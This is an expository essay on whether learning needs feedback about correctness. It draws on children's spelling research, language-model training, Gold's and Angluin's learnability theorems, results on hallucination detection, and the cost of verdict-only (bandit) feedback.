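# Feedback about correctness as a requirement for learning in people and machines

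## What feedback about correctness is, and what it would mean to require it

Feedback about correctness is information a learner gets about whether, or how far, something it has produced is right. Examples include a tick in an exercise book and the score a program gives a chatbot's answer. Teachers, psychologists and AI engineers rely on such feedback, but they disagree about whether learning requires it or is only faster with it.

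Spelling is a good first case because the right answer is seldom in doubt. A ten-year-old who reads a good deal and writes a page a day can learn some spelling even if nobody ever marks hers. She sees correctly spelled words in her books and remembers some of them. In the experiment behind *Learning Spelling From Meaning*, participants met invented words while reading and later wrote them to dictation. They produced the intended spelling for 30% of the words they had met, compared with 7% of words they had not. The child can also absorb patterns that no one points out. Children tend to write the short "e" sound as "ea" before a "d", as in "bread", even in made-up words, and *Exploring the influence of the home literacy environment on early literacy* cites this as evidence of learning without instruction. English spelling has many patterns that can be learned this way. *Does Spelling Still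 Matter—and If So, How Should It Be Taught?* (Pan, Rickard and Bjork, 2021) describes computer analyses of over 17,000 English words, in which simple sound-to-letter rules covered about half of the words and only 4% remained unpredictable after allowing for things like word origins.

She has more trouble with words she believes she can spell. If "definately" looks right to her, writing it a hundred times won't correct it, and she won't know to look it up. She has to see "definitely" in print and notice the difference. Progress without help seems slow. In the research that Pan and colleagues review, reading and writing both improve spelling modestly, though writing does so inconsistently. In a pooled analysis of 23 studies, explicit spelling lessons improved spelling by 0.43 standard deviations more than learning through reading and writing did.

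That figure does not measure the value of marking alone, because spelling lessons also include word lists, rules and study time. A larger natural experiment has the same problem. In 1987 California directed its public schools to stop teaching spelling as a separate subject. Some years later, more than two dozen eighth-graders wrote to a newspaper and misspelled "vandal" in nearly as many ways. The state restored spelling lessons in 1996, and scores then rose. But textbooks and drills had also disappeared and returned, so nobody can say how much the missing corrections had mattered.

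### The kinds of information a learner can get

Unlabelled data are examples with no indication of what is correct, like a stack of classmates' unmarked essays. A learner can still find regularities in them. *Short and long term representation of an unfamiliar tone distribution* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They got better at memorising new strings that followed the same rules and could judge whether further strings did, although nobody had told them that any rules existed. People who memorised random strings did not improve.

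A published book gives the pupil slightly more than that, since she can assume that someone has checked the spelling. Its words are positive examples, or items known to be correct. The book lacks negative examples, which are items known and marked to be incorrect, such as "definately" with a line through it. The same book may also contain many false statements about history, in which case it provides positive examples for spelling but unlabelled data for historical truth. This dual role matters a good deal for language models.

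A demonstration is a good output made by someone else for the learner to imitate. When a teacher writes "necessary" on the board, the demonstration is the same whatever the pupil wrote beforehand. Feedback, by contrast, depends on the learner's attempt. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback in text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, formally defines feedback as a function *h* that takes an input *x* and one or more outputs *y* and returns some judgement of those outputs. In the simplest version, *h*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if a person calls the output good and 0 if not.

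One of their examples shows how much the judgement can vary in content. A system has to translate a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese, and it produces "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A person might give this a score of 0.7. This is a verdict, feedback that consists only of "right" or "wrong" or a single number, and the system still has to find out what went wrong. A correction supplies the right answer, here "best" for "worst" and "is" for "are". An explanation describes the fault, for instance that "worst" reverses the meaning while "are" is a grammatical mistake. Some teaching software moves from one kind to another. One version of the tutor described in *Learning to read in first grade through a reading tutor* made pupils try again after they misread a word, then provided input if they failed a second time. This is roughly a verdict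 followed by a correction.

Feedback about correctness can itself be wrong. The actual right answer is called ground truth, and somebody's opinion of it may differ. In some of the studies that Pan and colleagues cite, spellcheckers caught at most about 80% of errors, and they typically miss "brake" where the writer meant "break". By 2008, wrong words of this sort had become the most common error in American student papers. A pupil who takes the absence of a red underline as approval may therefore learn mistakes.

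### Errors that learners notice for themselves

People can notice some of their own errors without help. In a dictation test in *Morpho-Orthographic Complexity in Affix Spelling in Hebrew*, the examiner gave children no feedback on what they wrote but accepted corrections they made on their own. A child who crosses out a word and rewrites it has checked it against something she already knows.

Self-correction can work only where a learner recognises the right answer more reliably than she produces it. The invented-word experiment gives a rough idea of the gap. Depending on how they had met the words, participants wrote 25% to 37% of them correctly, but picked the correct spelling out of six options 51% to 59% of the time. Guessing explains part of the difference, since choosing at random would score about 17%, but not all of it. So learners may be able to correct some of their own misspellings,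 but not the ones that look right to them.

Many classroom routines fall between the two. The *Horn-Ashbaugh Speller*, a popular American textbook of 1920, had pupils look at a word, cover it, write it from memory and then check it. The pupil does the comparing, but the right answer comes from the page, so it makes sense to count this as outside feedback. The same goes for a test that pupils correct themselves while the teacher spells each word aloud. Fitzsimmons and Loomer (1978), in *Spelling*, recount an experiment of the 1940s in which Thomas Horn tried this with 268 sixth-graders. He concluded that the corrected test alone gave 90% to 95% of the achievement of a full lesson with pronunciation and study. This is strong evidence that studying added little, but weaker evidence about the effect of correction, because all three of his groups corrected their tests.

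Outside feedback also doesn't have to come from a person. Someone who throws a ball can see that it missed, and someone who builds a bridge can see that it sags. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error), considers this the normal form of learning. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he says that a learner tries things and sees what works, and "No one has to tell you." He adds that the learner needs a goal, because without one no outcome is better or worse than another, and so there is nothing for the outcome to be feedback about.

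### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is often a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by changing these numbers, usually in stages.

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the next word, and a program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty at the last word is about 0.5 when the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, and about 4.6 when it gave 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Paris" more probable in that position, and repeats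 this process across the whole collection.

The model learns to spell at this stage even though nobody marks its spelling. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text, whereas a birthday that the text never gives cannot be inferred from any pattern. In this respect the model resembles the pupil, though it reads far more.

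Next comes fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to make those answers more probable, using the same arithmetic as before. In a common variant, the model writes the answers, people pick out the good ones, and the developers train on those, so people's judgments select what the model learns to imitate. According to Fernandes and colleagues, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned from human demonstrations and from model outputs with the highest possible rating. They point out that this method discards every output people didn't approve, and so loses whatever the model might have learned from it.

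Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. The model writes an answer *y* to a request *x*, and the answer receives a number, the reward. In the basic method the parameters then move in proportion to

*h*(*x*, *y*) · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*),

averaged over many requests and answers. The second factor is the direction of change that makes the answer *y* more probable, and the first is the reward, which sets how far to go. With rewards of 1 and 0, a successful answer becomes more likely and a failed one produces no push of its own. Practical versions usually subtract an average score first, so that below-average answers become less likely. The reward may come from checking a known solution or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from a second model that predicts how people would rate the answer. Either way the model need never see a correct answer. It gets a verdict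 on its own attempt.

*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, uses "fine-tuning" for everything after pretraining. Many researchers call this "post-training".

### Whether predicting the next word counts as feedback

Much of the machine evidence depends on how pretraining is classified, and papers use different terms for it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls pretraining unsupervised and lists a lack of negative examples among its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also stresses that no statement in the text carries a true-or-false label, and that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "unsupervised" for matching the distribution of text. They use "self-supervised", which implies that something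 in the process does a supervisor's job, for learning to predict each word from the ones before.

Sutton and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, debated this in September 2025. Sutton argued that a language model never gets feedback about the right thing to say, because its training contains no goal that would make one thing right. Patel replied that next-word prediction consists of predicting and then updating on the surprise, and he compared a model early in training to a child who tries a word and gets it wrong. Sutton disagreed, saying that the next word is what the model ought to say, not what the world does in response. He also objected that a learner out in the world has no text to show it what it should have done.

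Both have a point, because they are talking about different outputs. If the output is a guess at the next word, Patel is right. The model guesses the word and then learns from the difference between its guess and the actual word, much as a pupil covers a word, writes it and checks. In the terms above that is a correction, and the model gets one at every word. But the guess is compared with what some writer wrote, which may be false. Had the text read "The capital of France is Lyon", the same procedure would have pushed the model towards "Lyon" just as firmly. Pretraining also doesn't check whole answers written by the model. Each guess follows the real text, whatever the model guessed before, and according to the survey, errors can build up later, when the model has to continue from its own words.

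Whether matching the text amounts to being correct depends on the skill. Writers nearly always use standard spelling, so matching their text is close to spelling correctly. Their text is less reliable on facts and reasoning, where pretraining is better described as learning from unlabelled data. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't mark errors, unlike the imaginary classification task described by Kalai and colleagues, in which a learner sees valid responses marked with a plus and errors, such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?", marked with a minus.

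### Three claims, and what would refute them

People who say that learning needs feedback may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The strongest claim is that feedback is logically necessary, meaning that no learner of any design could acquire the skill from examples alone, however many it had. Only a proof could establish this, since a better learner might succeed where a worse one failed. A single success would refute it, provided that the learner can handle new cases and received no feedback. As a claim about all learning, it already looks untenable, because Reber's participants picked up rules that nobody had mentioned. Language models are a less clear counterexample, because anyone who agrees with Patel will say that they had feedback at every word. The claim is still worth debating for particular kinds of skill, such as mastering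 the grammar of a whole language. For those, a mathematician can specify what the learner sees and what counts as success, and then ask whether any procedure would succeed.

The claim of practical necessity is that real learners, with limited time, data and ability, will not become competent at some tasks without feedback, even if an ideal learner could. Researchers could refute this for a given task by giving two matched groups the same examples and number of attempts, withholding feedback from one, and finding that this group still reached the same standard. Edward Thorndike's early line-drawing experiments had roughly this form. The result would apply only to that task, so showing that people can learn to spell without feedback would be little evidence that they can learn surgery without it. If the learners could see their own mistakes, the result would show only that they didn't need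 outside feedback.

Calling feedback useful means only that learners get further, or get there sooner, with it than without it. Pan and colleagues describe two kinds of test that illustrate the difference between useful and necessary feedback. Practice tests taken after studying improve memory, and giving the right answers soon afterwards improves it further, so feedback is useful there. Tests taken before any studying help only if the learner then gets to study the right answers. That looks more like a requirement, although a demonstration might meet it just as well as a correction would.

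Usefulness also comes in degrees. Reading Rockets' *Explicit spelling instruction or invented spelling* cites a 2013 study in which children made greater progress when they got feedback on their invented spellings. In a study of vocabulary learning in a web application, corrective feedback improved recall by only 5.2 percentage points, according to the published *Correction*. To refute usefulness for a task, a fair comparison would have to find that learners who got feedback did no better on a retention test, which is given later and without feedback to separate lasting learning from better performance during practice. The comparison group should also use the time saved for something sensible, such as studying more examples, because feedback may help more than doing nothing but less than extra reading.

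## Mathematical results on learning from correct examples alone

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper on learning languages is one starting point for testing mathematically whether feedback is logically necessary for learning. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences, so his argument also works for sets of whole numbers, which are easier to follow.

Gold's set-up is a game. An adversary picks a target set from a family of sets. The learner knows the family but not which set is the target. It then receives examples one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions. Every example belongs to the target, and every member of the target eventually appears. After each example the learner names a set, and it wins if, from some point on, it always names the target. Nobody tells it whether a guess was right, and it need not know that it has won. It learns the family if it wins for every target in the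 family and every order of examples. Gold called this identification in the limit.

### A family that no learner can identify

Suppose the target is one of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, or the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards. A cautious learner might always name the smallest set that contains everything it has seen. It succeeds on every finite set, because its guess stops changing once the largest member has appeared. But if the target is the set of all whole numbers, it keeps naming larger and larger finite sets forever. A bolder learner might switch to "all whole numbers" once it has seen 1000, but it fails when the target is {1, 2, ..., 1000}.

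No strategy can identify every finite set of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers from correct examples alone. Suppose the adversary shows the number 1 over and over. This is a valid way to present {1}, so a learner that can identify {1} must eventually name it. The adversary then shows 2 repeatedly until the learner names {1, 2}, then moves on to 3, and so on. If the learner never names one of these sets, the adversary keeps repeating the same number, and the learner fails on that finite set. If the learner names each set in turn, every whole number eventually appears, so the target is the set of all whole numbers. But the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses, {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and never settles on the target.

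A learner is a fixed rule that turns examples into guesses, so for each learner, a target and a sequence of examples on which it fails exist from the start. The argument is therefore fair, even though it describes an adversary that picks the target as it goes along. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a proof of the same form and explains that reading the learner's mind is only a figure of speech.

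Cognitive scientists have long used Gold's theorem in debates about how children acquire grammar, and Johnson shows that many of them misread it. The theorem does not depend on how complex a language is, but Terrence Deacon, for instance, wrote in 1997 that Gold had proved that nobody could discover rules as complex as those of a natural language without explicit error correction. A learner can trivially learn any single language, however complex, by always naming it. An infinite family of languages is also easy to learn if no two of them share a sentence, because the first example identifies the language. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a family are nested inside one another. A better memory or a built-in preference for certain guesses doesn't help, because the proof covers every possible learning rule.

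### What marked errors add

Gold also considered a version in which every whole number eventually appears, marked with a plus if it belongs to the target and a minus if it doesn't. The learner can now succeed by listing the sets in the family and always guessing the first one that agrees with every mark so far.

Suppose the list begins with the set of all whole numbers, followed by {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the target is {1, 2, 3}. After "1, plus" the learner guesses all whole numbers. "5, minus" rules that out, so the guess becomes {1}. "3, plus" rules out {1} and {1, 2}, so the guess becomes {1, 2, 3}, which no later mark can rule out. The rule works for any list because only finitely many sets come before the target. Each of them differs from the target on at least one number and is ruled out when that number is eventually marked.

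Without examples marked as incorrect, the same rule fails, because no correct example ever contradicts "all whole numbers". Wherever that set is placed in the list, infinitely many finite sets come after it, and the learner can never reach them.

Horning's Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), summarises Gold's results on learning languages. Gold found that no learner can identify even the finite-state languages, one of the simplest classes in the theory of grammar, from valid sentences alone. If the learner also sees strings marked as invalid, it can identify the much richer class of context-sensitive languages.

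These marks are negative examples rather than feedback, because they apply to numbers that someone else chose and the learner still hears nothing about its own guesses. In this game, feedback would help the learner just as much. A learner that could propose numbers and get a verdict on each could work through 1, 2, 3 and so on and collect all the marks itself. If it got verdicts on the sets it named, it could go down the list until it was told that one was right.

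The order of the examples can also make up for the lack of marked errors, according to another of Gold's results that Horning reports. If a program of a certain restricted type generates the sequence of correct examples, a learner can identify even more than it can with marked errors. The learner can guess programs instead of sets, picking the first program on a list that would have produced exactly the examples seen so far, in the same order. Any program that generates a different sequence will eventually get the next item wrong. This resembles next-word prediction, where each guess is checked against the next word in the text.

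### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families of sets a learner can identify from positive examples. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) restate her condition in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Each set *L* in the family must have a "tell-tale", a finite subset *T* of *L* such that no other set in the family contains *T* and lies wholly inside *L*. Once all of *T* has appeared, the learner can name *L* knowing that the target is not a smaller set within it.

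In the unlearnable family, {1, 2, 3} has the tell-tale {3}, because every set in the family that contains 3 also contains 1 and 2. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale. Any finite collection of numbers has a largest member *n*, so the set {1, 2, ..., *n*} contains the whole collection but is smaller than the set of all whole numbers. The family is unlearnable only because it includes the set of all whole numbers, and without that set the cautious learner would always succeed.

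A different family consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The multiples of *i* have the tell-tale {*i*}. For example, the only sets in the family that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these fits strictly inside the multiples of 6. A learner can therefore guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. If the target is the multiples of 6 and the examples begin 18, 12, 30, 6, the learner guesses the multiples of 18, then of 12 twice, then of 6, and never changes its guess again. This family also includes the set of all whole numbers, which has infinitely many of the family's other sets nested inside it. But if that set is the target, the number 1 must eventually appear, and 1 belongs to no other set in the family.

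Tell-tales give a general recipe for learning, in which the learner names the first set on its list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. This works because any wrong set listed before the target either lacks some member of the target or contains the whole target and more. In the first case, the missing member eventually appears and rules the set out. In the second, the set's tell-tale can never appear in full, because the target would then contain the tell-tale and be smaller than the set, which the condition forbids. A computer program also needs some method of listing the tell-tales. Karbasi and colleagues note that few families meet the condition, which is why researchers usually read Angluin's theorem as bad news.

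### Producing valid items without naming the set

Many tasks don't require identifying the target. A child can spell well without being able to state the rules of English spelling, and people want a language model to write good sentences, not to identify the set of all good sentences. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) instead had the learner output an item after each example. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a member of the target that hasn't yet appeared among the examples. The examples are still all correct, an adversary still chooses their order, and nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are valid. Every candidate set must be infinite, so the learner never runs out of new items. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every list of candidates, including the lists on which identification is impossible.

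A small change to the unlearnable family shows how both can be true. If all the even numbers are added to each set, each candidate consists of the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit, except for one candidate that contains every whole number. Gold's adversary can still defeat any learner that tries to name the target, by releasing the odd numbers one at a time and mixing in the even ones. But the learner can easily produce valid new items by outputting even numbers that haven't appeared, even though it never finds out where the odd numbers stop.

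Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example uses arithmetic progressions, which are sequences of integers with equal gaps. If 7 and 10 both belong to a progression that continues upwards forever, so do 13, 16 and 19, whatever the true gap is. They then make the problem harder by adding an arbitrary finite collection of stray numbers to the progression. The learner can no longer be certain that any new number is valid, because every number seen so far might be a stray. It can still take the two largest numbers seen and continue upwards with the same gap. Some early outputs may be wrong. Once the learner has seen two members of the progression larger than any stray, all its later outputs are right, but it can't tell when it has reached that point.

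The general algorithm extends this idea. At step *t* it takes the first *t* candidates on the list and discards any that do not contain every example seen so far. It then keeps each remaining candidate that is contained in all the remaining candidates listed before it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call these candidates critical. Each critical candidate is contained in the one before it, and the algorithm outputs a new item from the last.

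This works because any candidate listed before the target that doesn't contain the whole target is eventually ruled out by an example it lacks. From then on, the target lies inside every surviving candidate listed before it, so it stays critical. Any critical candidate listed later lies inside the target. The innermost critical candidate is therefore either the target or a part of it, and everything in it is valid, though the algorithm may never determine which it is. No program can compare two infinite sets in full, so the computable version compares growing finite portions of them.

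Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is a strong result against the claim that learners need feedback. It shows that a learner can eventually stop making errors without anyone ever pointing one out. For an infinite list of candidates, the theorem doesn't say how long that takes. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) explains that, for a finite list, they also proved that a fixed number of distinct examples is enough, and that this number depends only on the list.

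### Covering the whole range

A learner that outputs only even numbers avoids invalid outputs, but it omits every odd number in the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed a similar trade-off in their own algorithm. Early on, it draws from sets that are too large, so some of its outputs are invalid. Later, it may draw from sparser and sparser parts of the target. They compare the early errors to hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent but false statements, and the later narrowing to "mode collapse", in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether any method could avoid the trade-off.

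Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most families, a generator can't have breadth without making errors. A generator has breadth if its possible outputs eventually include every member of the target that it hasn't seen, so one that also made no errors would match the unseen part of the target exactly. They proved that no such generator exists for a family that fails Angluin's condition, provided that one can compute whether any given string is among the generator's possible outputs. That can be computed for every system that writes one token at a time, including today's language models.

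The proof in Gold's game starts by supposing that an error-free generator with breadth exists. Eventually, its possible outputs and the examples would together make up exactly the target. Any number that was neither an example nor a possible output would then effectively have a minus mark. With all the marks available, the learner could guess the first set on the list that agrees with them and so identify the target, which would contradict Angluin's theorem. In the family with the even numbers, such a generator would have to produce every odd number up to the limit and none beyond it, which would reveal the limit.

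Kalavasis and colleagues also found the same impossibility for generators that may miss finitely many members of the target, as long as the generator's range of outputs eventually stops changing. With negative examples, however, error-free generation with breadth is possible for every list of candidates.

### Detecting a model's false statements

Karbasi and colleagues asked whether a program, the detector, could learn to tell if a language model produces false statements. In their version, the target is the set of all true statements, and the model is represented by the set of statements it can produce. The detector receives true statements one by one. It can check whether the model would produce a given statement and whether that statement belongs to a given candidate set. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer about whether the model can produce any statement outside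 the target.

Their first theorem is that hallucinations can be detected from positive examples for exactly those families that a learner can identify. Gold's adversary shows why no detector works for the first family of sets. Suppose the model can output every whole number. The adversary repeats 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, as it must if the target is {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector reports another, and so on. If this continues forever, the target is the set of all whole numbers, so all the model's outputs were valid, but the detector reported hallucinations infinitely often.

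The general proof shows how to build each kind of program from the other. A detector can take the current guess of a program that identifies the target and search through more and more items for one that the model produces but the guess excludes. To identify the target, a learner can run a working detector on each candidate set as though the set were a model. The learner uses the examples to rule out candidates that lack some member of the target, and the detector to rule out those that contain the whole target and something extra. It then chooses the first candidate that neither test rules out.

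Detection therefore works for the multiples of *i*. If the target is the even numbers, the smallest number seen will eventually be 2. From then on, a model that produces multiples of 4 passes, and a model that produces multiples of 3 fails once the detector has checked the number 3.

The second theorem shows that detection is possible for every list of candidates if every item is truthfully marked correct or incorrect. The detector reports no hallucination until it finds an item marked incorrect that the model can produce. Such an item eventually appears if the model can produce false statements, and never appears otherwise. The detector does not need to identify the target, but it can never confirm that the model is faultless, because the next item might reveal an error.

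### From the theorems to training on human ratings

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback, especially negative examples, is "fundamentally necessary" for detecting hallucinations automatically. They take this as theoretical support for RLHF. Kalavasis and colleagues say more cautiously that feedback after pretraining "can be crucial" for reducing hallucinations while keeping a wide range of outputs.

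The theorems show that positive examples aren't enough for certain families of languages and that adding negative examples is enough, but they don't show that negative examples are necessary. Gold's result about program-generated sequences is one case where something else is enough. The task also differs, because the detector judges a fixed model whereas RLHF changes the model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that a generator can become error-free without negative examples. The result on breadth bears more directly on training, but a developer can still choose to give up some range. Kalavasis and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. A less extreme model that answers common questions and declines obscure ones might suit many users.

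The assumption about marks is harder to meet. The theorems require every possible statement to eventually arrive with a correct mark, but human raters see only a tiny fraction of what a model could produce, and they sometimes approve falsehoods. A single wrong mark can make the simple strategies in the proofs fail. If someone gives a minus to a true statement that the model can produce, the detector will report a hallucination from then on. A learner that guesses the first set agreeing with all the marks will permanently discard the target after one wrong mark. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a better detector could work with unreliable marks.

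The theorems also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. Karbasi and colleagues argue that this strengthens their impossibility result, because there is no reason to expect falsehoods to help a detector that fails without them. That seems right, but the assumption weakens the more encouraging result about generation, because one false statement among the examples would make Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm discard the true target.

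In these theorems, "possible" means possible eventually, which could take longer than anyone can wait. The impossibility results don't apply to finite lists of candidates, which always meet Angluin's condition, however long they are. Even with a finite list, though, the learner may wait indefinitely without being sure of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidates, which can be represented as all the whole numbers and just the even numbers. After seeing a million even numbers, the learner still can't be sure which candidate is the target, because an odd number might come next.

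### Random examples and the evidence of absence

Gold's adversary wins by holding back the next number for as long as it needs to. Ordinary text has no such adversary behind it, and in his 1969 thesis Horning showed how much difference this can make. He assumed that each example is an independent random draw from the target language. Each candidate grammar states how probable every sentence is, and the learner starts with a prior probability for each grammar, meaning how likely it is before any examples arrive. After examples *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the learner picks the grammar *G* with the highest value of

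P(*G*) · P(*x*₁ | *G*) · P(*x*₂ | *G*) · ... · P(*x*ₖ | *G*).

When examples are drawn at random with known probabilities, the learner can draw conclusions from what it hasn't seen. Suppose the examples come from either {1, 2, 3} or {1, 2, 3, 4}, with each number in the set equally likely, and no 4 has appeared in 20 draws. The observed sequence has probability (1/3)²⁰ under the smaller set and (1/4)²⁰ under the larger one, which is about 315 times less. The draws are consistent with both sets but strongly favor the smaller one. The same reasoning works against the set of all positive whole numbers. If that set produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, the chance of seeing nothing above 3 is about 7% after 20 draws and less than two in a million after 100.

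Horning worked through an example with ten short strings of the letters "a" and "b", each containing an even number of a's. He compared a grammar that allows every string with one that allows only strings with an even number of a's. No valid string could contradict the first grammar. He measured improbability in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability. The restrictive grammar is more complicated, so its prior improbability is 23 bits, compared with 15 for the permissive one. But the ten strings are more probable under the restrictive grammar, at about 51 bits compared with 64. Using only valid strings, he therefore found the restrictive grammar about 44 times as probable as the permissive one.

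Horning proved that, given enough examples, the probability of picking anything other than the best grammar falls below any chosen level. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior probability among those that generate the same sentences with the same probabilities as the true source. This doesn't contradict Gold's result, because misleading sequences like the adversary's still exist but together become very improbable. Horning admitted that independent draws are a strong assumption, and that it certainly fails in some applications.

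Random examples aren't enough, because the learner also needs to know something about their probabilities. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a result, published by Angluin in 1988, that the families that were unlearnable in Gold's game stay unlearnable with random examples if the learner knows nothing about how often each member of the target comes up. Any given learner will, for some target and some set of probabilities, fail to settle on the right answer at least a third of the time. In the number example, if 4 belongs to the target but comes up once in a trillion draws, the learner can't conclude anything from its absence in the first hundred.

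Later work has looked for weaker assumptions that still let a learner treat a string's absence as evidence. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992), the learner doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as it can compute a minimum probability for each string in each language that contains it. It can then work out roughly how long to wait before treating a missing string as evidence. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi outline a result similar to Horning's, that for a wide class of languages a learner can recover the exact process that generates the sentences from observed sentences alone.

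These conditions seem much easier to meet for spelling than for facts. A pupil who has seen "definitely" in print hundreds of times, and never "definately", has good reason to think the second spelling is wrong, because an accepted variant would probably have appeared by now. But the absence of a date from the text is almost no evidence about whether it is an obscure person's birthday.

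## How much a verdict, a correction or an unlabelled example tells a learner

Suppose a learner has to find the one right answer among eight options and has no idea which it is. A correction identifies the answer after one try, whatever the learner guessed. A verdict identifies it only if the guess was right, and otherwise leaves seven options. The right answer is equally likely to turn up on any try from the first to the eighth, so with verdicts alone the learner needs (1 + 2 + ... + 8)/8 = 4.5 tries on average. With no feedback, it learns nothing about which option is right, however many times it guesses.

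Information theory measures these differences in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one option out of eight takes three bits, and a correction supplies all of them. The first verdict supplies about 0.54 bits on average, because the learner can nearly predict that it will be "wrong", as it is seven times out of eight. With 1,000 options, a correction supplies about ten bits and the first verdict about 0.01.

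Verdicts convey so little because they test one option at a time, and a yes-or-no answer about several options at once can convey much more. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, study learners that may ask whether the right answer lies in some set of options. In their example, a doctor tries a drug that works against several known species of bacteria and learns from one treatment whether any of them is causing the infection. With eight options, a learner that may ask about any set can always find the right one in three questions, by asking about four options, then two of the remaining four, then one of the remaining two.

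### Groups without names

Unlabelled examples can teach a learner a good deal. For example, a heap might contain leaves from two species, oak and beech, whose lengths cluster around 4 cm and 9 cm. A learner that measures enough of them can work out that there are two kinds and put the boundary at about 6.5 cm. But however many it measures, it can't work out which kind is oak, because swapping the two names wouldn't change any of the lengths.

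If the lengths never overlapped, one labelled leaf would be enough to name both groups. But suppose one leaf in ten of each species falls on the wrong side of the boundary. A learner that relies on one labelled leaf then has a 10% chance of swapping the names. Going by the majority of three labelled leaves reduces the risk to 2.8%, five to 0.9%, and nine to 0.09%. Each extra pair of labels cuts the risk to roughly a third of its previous value.

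Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved in 1995 that this pattern is general. Once a learner knows the groups, its error falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples, towards the lowest level that the overlap allows. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate a later version in which the learner knows the shape of each group but not its name or its share of the total. With *u* unlabelled and *l* labelled examples, and far more of the former, the avoidable error is roughly

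1/*u* + e^(−*Dl*),

where *D* is larger the less the groups overlap. Doubling the unlabelled examples halves the first term, while doubling the labelled ones squares the second, which is already a small fraction.

The exponential gain depends on the learner assuming the right shapes for the groups. Sinha and Belkin show that if those shapes are slightly wrong, labels reduce the error quickly only until it is about as large as the mismatch. After that the error falls in proportion to 1/√*l*, so halving it takes four times as many labels, and further unlabelled examples don't help.

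Some tasks don't require labels. If the learner already knows what oak and beech leaves look like and only wants to know what share of the heap is oak, it learns at the same rate from unlabelled leaves as from labelled ones. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) also attributes this result to Castelli and Cover. But a learner does need labels to tell right answers from wrong ones. A language model can sort its own answers into groups that agree with each other, and some developers reward the largest group, but this assumes that the majority is right.

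### The price of verdicts when there are many options

With two options, a verdict tells the learner as much as a correction, since "wrong" leaves only one possibility. The difference grows with the number of options, and computer scientists have measured it in a setting they call bandit feedback. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2008) applied the idea to sorting items into *k* classes in *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction*. The learner sees an item, names a class and is told only whether it was right. A website that shows an advert gets the same kind of feedback, since it can record whether the visitor clicked but not which other advert would have worked.

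One of their methods shows why a learner can make more mistakes with verdicts than with corrections. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, at least one of them perfect, and always gives the answer that the most surviving rules support. When the verdict is "wrong", it discards every rule that gave that answer. With *k* possible answers, the most popular one has the support of at least 1/*k* of the surviving rules, so each mistake removes at least that fraction, and a learner that starts with *N* rules makes at most *k* ln *N* mistakes. For 1,000 rules and eight possible answers, the limit is 55 mistakes. With corrections, the learner could also discard the rules that gave any other wrong answer. Each mistake would then remove at least half of the surviving rules, so the learner would make at most nine mistakes.

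Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that for any set of rules, if one of the rules is perfect, a learner with verdicts need make at most 8*k* log *k* times as many mistakes as a learner with corrections. For some sets of rules, it must make at least (*k* − 1)/2 times as many. This happens when every combination of answers is possible, so that nothing the learner finds out about one item helps with the next. The learner then faces the eight-option puzzle afresh each time and makes an average of 3.5 wrong guesses before the right one. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, later removed the logarithm for learners that may guess at random, which leaves a factor proportional to *k*.

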